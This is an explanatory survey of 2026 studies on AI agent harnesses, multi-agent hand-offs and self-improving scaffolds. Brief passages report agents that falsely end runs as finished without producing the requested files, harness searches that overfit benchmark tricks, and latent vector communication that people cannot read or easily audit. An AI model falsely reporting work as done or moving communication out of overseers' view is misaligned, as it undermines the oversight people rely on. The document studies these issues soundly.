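Components can interfere with each other even without a hand-off. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five common harness components, each a block of instructions in a single model's prompt: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining facts, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five, measured as overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On math problems, 43% were solved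 with a combination of three components and 24% with all five.

Using the full set of components hurt more capable models less. The best combination beat the full set by 19% on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and by almost nothing on Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu used ten random seeds only for the small model's test on factual questions, so the trend is suggestive. If it holds, unnecessary components in larger models mostly add computation and delay rather than cause wrong answers.

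### Messages that people can read

When one language model sends text to another, the receiving model has to rebuild from the words, layer by layer, an internal representation of the problem that the sending model had already built. *Beyond tokens* (2026) compares three ways to pass on more of that work. Embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words before processing them, carry the least information but still work when developers change the model. Hidden states are vectors from inside the network and include intermediate results. The KV cache, which a model uses to refer back to text it has already processed, contains the most information. Hidden states and caches require the two models to have similar designs.

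A vector has room for much more information than a word piece. A model that chooses among 100,000 word pieces can convey at most about 17 bits with each one, since $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits. Most of those bits are irrelevant to any given task, so the gap in useful information is far smaller.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents that pass on their KV caches instead of text. According to *KVMARK* (2026), hand-offs like this have consistently been more accurate than passing text in tests of math, common sense and coding, without extra training. Because a whole cache is a lot of data to send, *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending only a single layer's part of it.

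Much of this improvement probably comes from making the agents less separate. A copy of the same model that receives the entire cache is in nearly the same position as a single model that kept working and received a new instruction. People can no longer read what passes between the agents, and tampering becomes hard to detect. *KVMARK* addresses the tampering problem with a hidden watermark designed to break if someone alters the cache on its way to the next agent.

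The loss from communicating in readable text is separate from the loss from splitting a system into components. A developer could measure the loss from text by running the same team twice, once exchanging text and once exchanging vectors. Kim and colleagues expect that vectors could change their results, because writing everything out as text sets a minimum cost and delay for every exchange.

Developers can lose less information while still passing text between components. In the doctor's recording, the message needed one more word and two probabilities. A worker that reports on a file can quote the relevant lines along with its summary and say what it didn't check. The receiving component can also have access to the original, as Waymo's decoder does, though the readable message then gives a weaker guarantee. Longer messages also take people more time to read.

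### What splitting buys in return

The clearest benefit is parallel work. If three research jobs take ten minutes each, three agents can finish them in ten minutes, while one agent would need thirty. The gain is larger when the jobs depend less on one another. In Kim and colleagues' financial analysis task, each worker only had to supply a short report, while the agents in PlanCraft had to keep track of the same changing situation. Lance Martin's research assistant fits this pattern, since he ended up dividing the research but not the writing.

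A good place to split a bug fix might therefore be after the diagnosis. Finding the cause may require reading thousands of lines, most of which turn out not to matter, but the plan for a two-line fix can be short and complete. If several workers split the diagnosis, they would have to pass on what they had noticed before anyone knew which details were important.

Splitting also gives each component a fresh context. A worker that starts with a clear assignment doesn't carry forty turns of failed attempts, and Tran and Kiela's tests with corrupted text suggest that this can matter when the old context is misleading. The orchestrator benefits too, since it receives a page of results instead of everything each worker read. A single agent can get some of these benefits by summarizing its own history and starting again, but its summary also loses information.

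The remaining benefit is an independent check, which sometimes depends on losing information. A reviewer that sees only a patch and its test results can't be misled by the author's explanation. If it also sees the author's reasoning, it may find subtler bugs, but it may also adopt the author's mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which agents criticized one another's forecasts and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A developer can keep the check independent by having the reviewer record its judgment before it sees anyone else's.

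## Whether hand-built harnesses still help as models improve

The costs and benefits of dividing work among agents depend on the model that does the work. Sutton's claim, applied to harnesses, is that structure that helps this year's model will stop helping a better one. Researchers can test this by running one model in several harnesses, then repeating the comparison with a stronger model. Most of these studies date from 2026 and concern software, and their results conflict.

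### From a fixed workflow to a bare command line

When Xia and colleagues released *Agentless* in July 2024, its fixed workflow beat every open-source agent that chose its own steps, and it cost about $0.70 per bug. OpenAI used it to show how well GPT-4o and o1 could write code. Xia and colleagues questioned complex agents partly because models at the time were limited, so their result may not hold with better models.

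Agents that chose their own steps needed hand-built help too. The special tools that the *mini-swe-agent* developers made in 2024 were part of SWE-agent, which gave the model commands for finding and editing code. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) credit SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that redesigning the interface can greatly improve an unchanged model's score.

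Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, used SWE-bench's public results to see how long that advantage lasted. They compared larger harnesses with *mini-swe-agent*, which gives the model only a command line, on matching models:

| Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| *mini-swe-agent* | 52.8% | 64.9% |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 points | +4.1 points |
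| OpenHands | +13.6 points | +5.5 points |
| A harness listed as "Tools" | +10.4 points | +7.5 points |

Claude 4 Sonnet with a bare command line fixed more bugs than the older model did in SWE-agent, and nearly as many as it did in OpenHands. A developer who skipped building the interface and waited for the next model would have lost little performance.

Some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since a better model leaves fewer unsolved bugs for a harness to fix. But OpenHands's advantage shrank even as a share of the bugs that *mini-swe-agent* missed, from 29% with the older model to 16% with the newer one. The "Tools" entry's share fell only from 22% to 21%. Different teams submitted these results, probably with different settings, so a controlled test would be better evidence.

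### One machine, one model and 24 hours

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran such a test on machine-learning tasks. The tasks come from MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle in which contestants train a model to make predictions from supplied data. An agent succeeds if its entry would have won a medal against the human contestants.

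Developers have built harnesses for this benchmark that use trees of candidate solutions, competing populations of programs and teams of specialized agents. Published results usually come from different models on different hardware, so it's unclear which part of a system produced its score. Brilliantov and colleagues gave every system the same model, one graphics processor and, in the main comparisons, 24 hours. Most runs used GLM 5.2, a strong Chinese model with downloadable weights.

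The study first tested a plain chat interface, in which the model received a description of the data and had to write a complete program in one reply. The harness ran the program and sent back any error. The study compared this with a session in which the model could read and write files and run commands itself. Both setups had six hours to produce one entry. Giving the model a shell and files produced the largest gain in the study, and even Gemma 4, a much smaller model from Google, benefited.

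Next they chained six-hour sessions together under an outer search program. They tried continuing from the latest solution, continuing from the best so far, balancing good solutions against neglected ones, and starting over each time. The largest average difference between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, well within the noise.

They then removed the outer search and let one agent, called Malena, work in a single session for the full 24 hours. It won medals 59.4% of the time, 7 to 12 percentage points more often than the search rules. The run records suggest that Malena did better because it usually built one general pipeline and spent the remaining time altering it, so it could reuse trained models and keep testing on the same held-out data. Independent sessions each chose their own test data, so the harness was probably comparing scores that weren't on a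 common scale. The entry the harness chose from those sessions was 6.8 percentile points below the best one available, compared with 1.9 points for Malena.

Adding more agents didn't help either. On 14 tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, Malena alone won medals 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% when it was encouraged to delegate to subagents and 52.4% when three copies ran in parallel, though neither drop was statistically significant. When the three copies could also broadcast messages to one another, the rate fell to 33.3%, a statistically significant drop. The copies shared one processor, so the experiment compared ways of using a fixed amount of computing power and did not test whether extra machines would help.

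#### Against published systems

Finally, Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published harnesses on 30 tasks. These are the medal rates, with a dash where they didn't report a test:

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
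| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

With GLM 5.2, the plain agent won medals in 62.5% of the competitions and the best published harness in 47.1%, the widest margin over the runner-up in the table. With Kimi K3, which is at least as strong a model, Malena tied with Arbor on medals and led it by 4 percentile points on the leaderboard. Arbor's lead with DeepSeek V4 Flash is within the noise.

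Gemma 4 is the exception. With it, MLEvolve's entries beat 43% of the human ones on average and Malena's beat 32%, a significant difference, but their medal rates were too close to tell apart. MLEvolve uses the older approach, in which the harness keeps a tree of programs and prompts the model for one piece of work at a time. A weak model may do better with short requests than with a day-long session, especially one like Gemma, whose smaller context window forces it to summarize its history more often. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that training models to work as coding agents replaces the structure people used to build around them, and they cite Sutton.

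The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, NatureBench, where agents try to beat published results from recent scientific papers. With GLM 5.2, Malena succeeded on 21.7% of tasks and AiScientist on 17.5%. With Kimi K3, they were nearly tied, at 26.7% and 27.1%.

#### What the plain agent costs and what it keeps

Malena used far more tokens than AiScientist. With GLM 5.2, its model fees were $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95. Malena resends its entire history to the model at every turn, and the volume is so large that the fees add up even though providers charge much less for text the model has already processed. AiScientist starts shorter conversations instead. The $10 difference matters little here because a day of GPU time costs between $24 and $85. Fixing a bug doesn't need a GPU, so model fees would make up most of the cost, and a structured system that keeps its conversations short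 might be cheaper.

Malena also has a harness, which registers finished entries, runs jobs in the background, and includes a tool that reports the time left and how busy the hardware is. Removing both the job tools and the time-and-hardware tool cut the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%. Removing only the job tools did not lower the rate, so the agent apparently needed the time-and-hardware tool. But when the harness reported the time at fixed points in the run, the medal rate fell to 48.9%.

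Brilliantov and colleagues list several limits. The competitions are public, so models may have seen solutions in training, and the researchers had to repair faults in four of the tasks. Some of the confidence intervals are "wide enough to preclude strong claims about effect size", though they think there is good evidence that Malena is no worse than its rivals. Most of the interventions worked within a single agent, so the study provides less evidence about careful coordination among several.

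They also mention "possible asymmetry in tuning effort" between their own system and the others, and one of their checks shows that tuning can change the results. On ten tasks, MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash had a medal rate of 0% at the model's maximum reasoning setting and 25% at the medium setting, because shorter reasoning let it try more than three times as many programs. They used the medium setting, but another competing system may have had a tuning problem that nobody found.

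### Fixing bugs and writing programs from scratch

Hu and colleagues also ran controlled tests with ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, comparing *mini-swe-agent* with OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness with many built-in tools. On 300 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 percentage points (18 bugs) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (8 bugs) with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode barely helped the oldest model, helped the middle ones more, and scored 34.3% with the newest, against 33.7% for *mini-swe-agent*. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complicated harness and later too strong to need one.

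On other tasks the trend went the opposite way. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program and must write a new one that behaves the same way, often in tens of thousands of lines. Only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. On the full benchmark, OpenCode scored 8.8 points higher than *mini-swe-agent* with the strongest Qwen model and 7.3 points higher with the strongest DeepSeek model. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, where an agent has to work out how to use an existing project for a new purpose.

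Hu and colleagues offer two reasons. Bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine, and developers may have trained models heavily on it because the benchmark is so prominent. If training is the main reason, harnesses will also lose their lead on ProgramBench once developers train models for that kind of work. That would match the forecast by the researcher who summarized Drexler's report, but two benchmarks at one point in time aren't enough to confirm that integrated systems will keep catching up.

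To find out which parts of a harness helped, Hu and colleagues added them one at a time to *mini-swe-agent* and ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks:

| Added component | Strongest Qwen model | Strongest DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Subagents designed for this task | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Automatic compression of the history | −4.9 points | −3.9 points |
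| All five kinds of component together | +7.4 points | +6.2 points |

They tried two sets of subagents. One followed the stages of software development, with separate agents for requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair, and it lowered both models' scores. The other had one agent to study how the original program behaves, one to compare the two programs' outputs, and one to review the finished work. This set gave the largest gain of any single component. People designed both sets, but the one that lowered scores copied how software companies divide up jobs, which is close to what Sutton meant by building in "how we think we think".

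The successful harness mostly changed how the agent explored. In one task, the agent had to recreate jq, a tool for processing data files. With the plain harness, it tested the original program 133 times, and its version passed 25% of the task's tests. With all the components, it tested the original 43 times, and its version passed 68%.

Another way to test whether work on a harness helps is to compare its successive releases while keeping the model fixed. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, running 35 releases of Qwen Code on 50 SWE-bench tasks. The releases fixed 30.5% of the bugs on average, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest had the highest rate, 39%. Tokens used per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

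This suggests that months of work on a harness may add nothing to its score, but it isn't strong evidence for the bitter lesson, because the model never improved. The researchers also stopped each task after ten minutes, which may have lowered the scores of later releases, since these took 18% more turns. Some updates had other purposes, such as supporting more languages.

### A preregistered test with the opposite result

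Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published predictions before collecting any data. One was that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which has to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace compared three designs:

- The baseline was ReAct, the standard loop in which a single agent alternates between thinking and using tools.
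- A planner-actor-rater design had one role divide up the task, another carry out the parts, and a third judge progress and ask for revisions.
- In a planner-then-executor design, the model wrote a plan without access to any tools, and a fresh copy received the plan and carried it out.

Five models answered 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst designs for each model, leaving out runs that a fault in Anthropic's interface had spoiled:

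| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

On the easier questions, the three Claude models behaved as predicted, and the accuracy of Opus, the strongest, barely depended on the design. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap, answering 84% correctly in the planner-actor-rater design and 56% with ReAct. So as models became more capable, the gains from structure moved to harder questions rather than disappearing, much as Hu and colleagues found with ProgramBench.

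The structured designs also did less work. On the harder questions, the planner-then-executor design averaged 6.4 tool calls per attempt, compared with 22 for ReAct. When a tool call failed partway through, agents in the structured designs still reached the right answer more than half the time, compared with 38% for ReAct. Gemini with a separate planner and executor had the highest accuracy on the harder questions, 86%, and the lowest cost, $0.23 per correct answer. People also propose this kind of split for safety.

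Several features of the experiment weaken it as evidence against the bitter lesson. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two designs had a search tool and a text editor, so comparisons with ReAct reflect differences in tools as well as structure, as Starace points out. The fault in Anthropic's interface spoiled about a fifth of Opus's runs in the two structured designs on the harder questions. If those runs count as wrong answers, Opus's gap falls from 28 points to 14.

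Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, although the original plan had it on. This could matter a great deal, because a model that reasons before it acts can plan and check its own work. A planner and a rater supply those same steps, so the planning stage may have replaced an ability that switching off reasoning had removed.

The design didn't help every model. Haiku answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly as both planner and executor, its worst result. Starace had also predicted that planning first would help on tasks that involve reading files, but it didn't. These results suggest that one team's finding about a harness may not transfer to a different model.

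### One attempt or many

A harness can raise a score by making a model succeed more reliably at things it could already do, or by letting it do something it couldn't. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a harness raises $p$ from 30% to 80%, a gain of 50 points on a single attempt. With ten attempts, the model succeeds at least once 97% of the time without the harness and almost always with it, so the gain shrinks to about 3 points. But if $p$ was zero without the harness, no number of extra attempts could have replaced it.

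In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to harnesses improved by automatic search, using up to 128 attempts per task. On LawBench, a test that includes predicting the charges in a legal case, the improved harness let a model with 20 billion parameters beat one with 120 billion by 16 points on the first attempt. The larger model was ahead from the eleventh attempt on, and after 64 attempts it had solved 60% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the smaller model.

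The improved harness mostly made the small model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. With the original harness, the model solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. With the improved one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. The improved harness's lead shrank from 25 points on the first attempt to 3 after 64.

The pattern was similar on hard questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. After 128 attempts, the improved harnesses had solved 71% to 73% of these questions, compared with 71% for the original harness and 78% for a larger model with the original harness. The improved harnesses had matched the larger model on the average over all difficulties, even though they fell short on hard questions.

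But some gains were real extensions. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search, so it never found the right article in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone-style apps, the improved harnesses eventually solved 89% to 92%, up from 83%. Kim, Seo and colleagues think harnesses can add more when an agent's actions determine what information it sees next.

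These results fit Sutton's account fairly well. A good harness often substitutes for more computation, and its advantage fades when someone adds that computation. But most users get only one attempt or can't tell which of 64 answers is right, so a harness that makes success routine is valuable to them now, even if 64 attempts become cheaper later. Some of the gains may also be narrow. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined an automatically improved harness for a small Qwen model and traced 54% of the gain to generally useful mechanisms, 23% to extra computation, and 23% to tricks fitted to the benchmark, including a warning against any patch that adds 12 lines or more.

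### When a plain harness is not enough

Bare shells work well only with models that can handle them. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer's graphics card. In 127 of 357 runs, the agent created none of the files it had been asked for, and 85 of those runs ended normally, as if the work were done. This happened in 69% of runs with *mini-swe-agent* and in 6% with Mingbird, Wang and Huang's own harness for small models.

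Mingbird was designed around six checks that run before it accepts a claim that the work is finished. Turning off all six made little difference, but turning off a rule that blocks repeated actions cut the smallest model's score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was unclear from the results whether harnesses matter more or less as small models grow, partly because the best harnesses already had perfect scores on many of the 18 tasks.

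Larger models can also have trouble operating a harness's tools. On 45 SWE-bench tasks in *When Agents Fail* (2026), between 26% and 64% of Kimi K2.7's runs were valid, depending on the harness, while nearly all runs with DeepSeek's model were. The result of a harness comparison can therefore depend on whether the model can operate the tools at all, which has little to do with how well the harness organizes the work.

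*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) found that specialized structure still helped GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover, an agent with a scaffold written for these games beat a general agent. The scaffold only organized the information and controlled when to start again, without adding rules or solutions. The general agent already had instructions about resetting a lost game but didn't follow them reliably. When a short script did the resetting for it, the agent recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap.

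Rodionov had earlier found that better models and more reasoning effort often mattered more than the differences between scaffolds, so gains from models and gains from scaffolds can coexist. The specialized scaffold also used more computation, and the experiments don't separate the effect of that from the effect of better organization.

### Scores that ignore safety

On tasks that models have trained on heavily, the evidence supports Sutton's argument against structure meant to improve performance. In bug fixing and machine-learning competitions, a strong model with a shell now does about as well as one in an elaborate harness, and sometimes better. On newer or less routine tasks, good structure still raises scores by several points, including for strong models. Hu and colleagues did not include *Agentless*, which uses a completely fixed workflow, in their controlled tests, so it is unclear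 how far such a workflow would trail with a 2026 model.

Developers who want readable steps for safety therefore can't count on performance gains to justify keeping them. These experiments didn't test how much safety measures reduce performance. Hu and colleagues divide a harness into 12 modules and set aside permissions and logging, which they treat as engineering support or outside constraints. In their bug-fixing and ProgramBench tests, both harnesses ran in containers with no network access, so the comparison doesn't measure how much that isolation reduced performance. Even Malena, the minimal agent, could run only commands from a short approved list. That list is a weak limit because it includes Python, but the researchers kept it when they removed the search trees.

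The scores also don't measure whether a harness makes an agent safer or easier to supervise. Arbor keeps a tree of the ideas it has tried and their results, which a supervisor could read in a few minutes, while Malena leaves the transcript of a session that can last a day. MLE-bench gives both the same credit for a medal. A harness that stopped an agent from deleting someone's files would gain no points for it, and would lose points if it occasionally blocked a useful command.

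These studies included some features that safety designers want, but for other reasons. The subagents that raised scores on ProgramBench could use only approved tools and had to return a report in a fixed form. The subagents that lowered scores had similar restrictions, so the restrictions alone don't explain the lower scores. Rodionov raised the general agent's average score on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points by encouraging it to stop and report when it met difficulty or uncertainty. A script then told the agent to continue, so nobody had to read the reports. Having a person read them would have slowed the agent down.

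## Whether structured systems can improve with more computation

Most of the harnesses in those tests stayed the same while the models inside them improved. Sutton objects that built-in knowledge doesn't get better as computation gets cheaper, and the same is true of a fixed harness. But developers can also use more computation to search for a better structure, make more model calls within the existing one, or train the parts to work together. If these methods keep improving results as computation grows, Sutton's objection applies much less to structured systems, although the resulting structure may be harder for people to read.

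### Searching over the structure

With DSPy, an early tool for this, a developer writes a sequence of model calls, and the software tries different instructions and worked examples for each call and keeps the ones that score best. The developer still chooses the steps, but two later systems search over those too. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a "meta-agent" writes new agents as code and builds on its earlier discoveries. AFlow searches over graphs that specify which call feeds into which.

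These searches can be expensive. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ADAS spent about $500 to produce a single agent for a set of abstract puzzles, using only 20 sample tasks. The paper attributes this cost to ADAS's reliance on final scores, which show that a candidate failed but not why. The paper's own system reads the records of each run. In one case, the records showed that a bug-fixing agent had submitted an empty patch because it committed its changes too early. The system could then add a check before submission, and that check alone raised the success rate by more than 2%.

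The self-improving harnesses of 2026 rewrite the code around the model, including how it manages memory, tools and stopping. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a simple version of the loop:

1. A coding agent, called the proposer, looks through a folder containing the code, scores and full run records of every harness tried so far.
2. It works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes a few new ones, each a single Python file.
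3. The program checks that each file has the right interface, then runs it with a frozen model on a set of practice tasks.
4. The program saves the new code, scores and records in the folder, and the loop starts again.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the harnesses that no other candidate beats on all measures, such as accuracy and the amount of text the model reads. The researchers test these harnesses on held-out tasks only after the search ends. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

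On three text-classification tasks, the best harness from this search averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much context. Most of the gain came from the run records. When the proposer saw only code and scores, its median harness scored 34.6%, and adding written summaries of the runs raised the median only to 34.9%. With the full records, the median was 50.0%.

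Lee and colleagues deliberately gave the proposer no rules about which earlier harness to build on. They expect the search to get better automatically as coding agents improve, which is close to what Sutton recommends. On the classification tasks, the search matched the accuracy of more structured search methods with a tenth as many evaluations, then exceeded it by more than 10 points.

There is some evidence against their forecast. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites experiments in which mid-sized models proposed changes to prompts and skills about as well as leading models did. If the same is true of whole harnesses, using a stronger model to propose changes won't help much.

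#### One search, edit by edit

Shah and Kathrotia also ran their own small search on bugs from SWE-bench Lite. They started with a 142-line harness that limited the agent to 12 turns and never shortened its history. The search could change one of the harness's four files at a time, and each change had to pass a check on separate validation tasks and stay under a token limit.

The first edit shortened any tool output more than two turns old, and accuracy on the practice and validation tasks rose fivefold. The second limited how much of a file or command output the agent saw at once, and stopped it from finishing before it had changed anything. The third raised the turn limit to 18, but the check rejected it because it used too many tokens and did worse on the validation tasks, despite doing much better on the practice tasks. The last edit prevented the agent from finishing until its changed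 files compiled and a test run succeeded.

The table gives the results on 40 new bugs:

| Harness | Bugs fixed | Tokens per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 | 114,800 |
| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 2 | 237,600 |
| Written rules added to the prompt | 1 | 60,500 |
| All four files rewritten at once, without checks | 17 | 451,600 |
| One file at a time, with checks | 16 | 46,700 |

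Making three attempts with the starting harness doubled the cost without improving results, because the agent filled its context with the same long files each time. The written rules forbade the agent from finishing without a tested change, but on one of the two projects it finished without one more often than before. The last two methods performed about equally well, but the careful search produced a harness that was nearly ten times cheaper to run.

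Much of this improvement came from fixing an obviously poor harness, and the test covered only 40 bugs. The result shows that a search can replace some of a harness engineer's work, but not that it will keep finding improvements after the obvious faults are gone.

More searching can make a harness worse, because a program that tries many candidates on a few practice tasks will eventually find tricks that work only on those tasks. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, an unrestricted search scored highest on its practice tasks but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks and more than doubled token use. In a rerun of Meta-Harness, *HERO* (2026) kept the starting harness whenever no candidate beat it. This prevents a loss on the tasks used for selection, but the chosen harness may still do worse on other tasks.

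Some results of these searches support the distinction between constraints and knowledge. Shah and Kathrotia report that rules forbidding something, such as editing unrelated files, consistently help agents more than step-by-step advice, which makes agents rigid when a task doesn't fit the template.

### More calls inside a fixed structure

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, repeats the same simple structure many times. It maintains a population of programs, asks language models to modify them, scores the results, and uses the best ones as the starting point for more changes. The user describes the goal and supplies the scoring function. The language models don't change during the process, so all the improvement comes from the search.

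*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes one iteration of the open-source system OpenEvolve. The system picks a parent program and several reference programs from one of three "islands", which are groups that evolve mostly separately so that the population doesn't converge on one idea too early. It then has the model modify the parent in a single request and scores the result. According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), a typical 100-iteration run of this kind of system makes about 134 model calls and uses roughly 2.2 million tokens.

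AlphaEvolve's best-known early result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve to find new bounds on how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. Problems like these suit this kind of search because a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, no matter how strange the program that produced it.

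More language model calls sometimes help a lot. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), language models wrote and revised a program that controls a simulated system. Going from 45 calls to 200 raised the success rate from 40% to 70% and shortened the program from 80 lines to 59. Two data points aren't enough to tell where the gains level off.

The scoring function limits what more model calls can achieve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number *n*, but scored it only when *n* was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all perfect squares, sometimes without identifying the principle behind it. For other numbers, its programs were only sometimes optimal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) warns that the search can also get stuck in loops where the score creeps up by chance without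 real progress.

A gain can also require many calls. Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write olympiad proofs, and reported that a harness raised its accuracy from 40.0% to 56.9% while using about 22 times as many tokens. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tests a simpler harness, in which the same model writes several proofs and then merges them. This harness gave no clear gain with five to seven calls, but it did with 40. The search rules that Brilliantov and colleagues tried on machine-learning competitions made no measurable difference. Extra calls seem to help most when something reliable, such as an exact score or a proof checker, can identify the good results.

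#### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known example of this kind of parallel work is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced a proof, with a Lean version, that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time.

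According to Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and formal verification took another 17. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work by one agent. *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes the work as a closed loop of constructing, correcting and verifying.

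The published accounts of the agent count and running time leave open the most relevant questions about the run's organization: whether people or an orchestrator assigned the agents' roles, what the agents sent one another, and how many contributed to the proof. The run is good evidence that a very large group of agents can make use of a very large amount of computation, at least on a problem where Lean can check the answer, but it is not evidence for a planner-executor design in particular.

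### Training the parts together

Developers can also use computation to train the component that divides up the work. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator and leaves the executors frozen. At points where the orchestrator must make a decision, training tries several options and follows each one to see how it turns out. The reward depends on how well the task goes, its cost, and whether the plans are complete enough to carry out.

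The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this at a larger scale for its model Kimi K2.5, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). The trained orchestrator can create up to 100 subagents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. Its reward has three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

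The first reward is for doing the task well, the second for working in parallel, and the third for finishing the assigned work. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ change during training. Rewarding parallel work can lead the orchestrator to create subagents that do nothing useful, so Moonshot also measures how much of the parallel work is real progress. Kimi K2.6 extended the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot hasn't published the full training method, so outsiders can't easily check how much the training contributed.

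The orchestrator in *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) learned to create more subagents for more complex tasks and to match their arrangement to the structure of the task. Even so, the resulting multi-agent system was not necessarily better than a single agent.

#### A model trained without its harness

It matters whether a model trains inside the structure it will later work in. In June 2026, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, tested this with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters in a simulated delivery job, where the score is profit per hour. They trained one copy with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained another with a method that makes the model summarize its history every eight actions and then work from the summary. Then they added different harnesses to both:

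| Harness added after training | No training | Ordinary training | Training with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | −3.07 | 5.80 | 5.48 |
| Debate between agents | −3.20 | 7.87 | 6.56 |
| Reasoning loop with a "cheat sheet" of advice | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| Reasoning loop with a structured memory | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |

The ordinary training raised the score by almost 9 in the minimal harness. Adding the cheat sheet or the structured memory then lowered that model's score slightly, though both helped the model that had trained with summaries. Chen and colleagues think the ordinarily trained model had learned to rely on the form of input it saw in training and couldn't use the extra information. They conclude that developers should train a model together with its harness.

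The debate harness is an exception, since it helped the ordinarily trained model most, and the experiment covers only one small model in one simulated job. Still, the results fit the concern that models will work best in arrangements like the ones they trained in. They also suggest another interpretation of the comparisons between plain and elaborate harnesses. A strong model may do well with a bare command line partly because its developers trained it with one. If so, some of the plain harness's advantage comes from a training choice that developers could have made differently.

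*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains one 8-billion-parameter model both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness. The model did about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification without a separate, stronger proposer.

### What a harness can compute that its model cannot

If training can produce good orchestrators, it might also teach a model to do everything its harness does, making the harness unnecessary. Gai and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this can fail.

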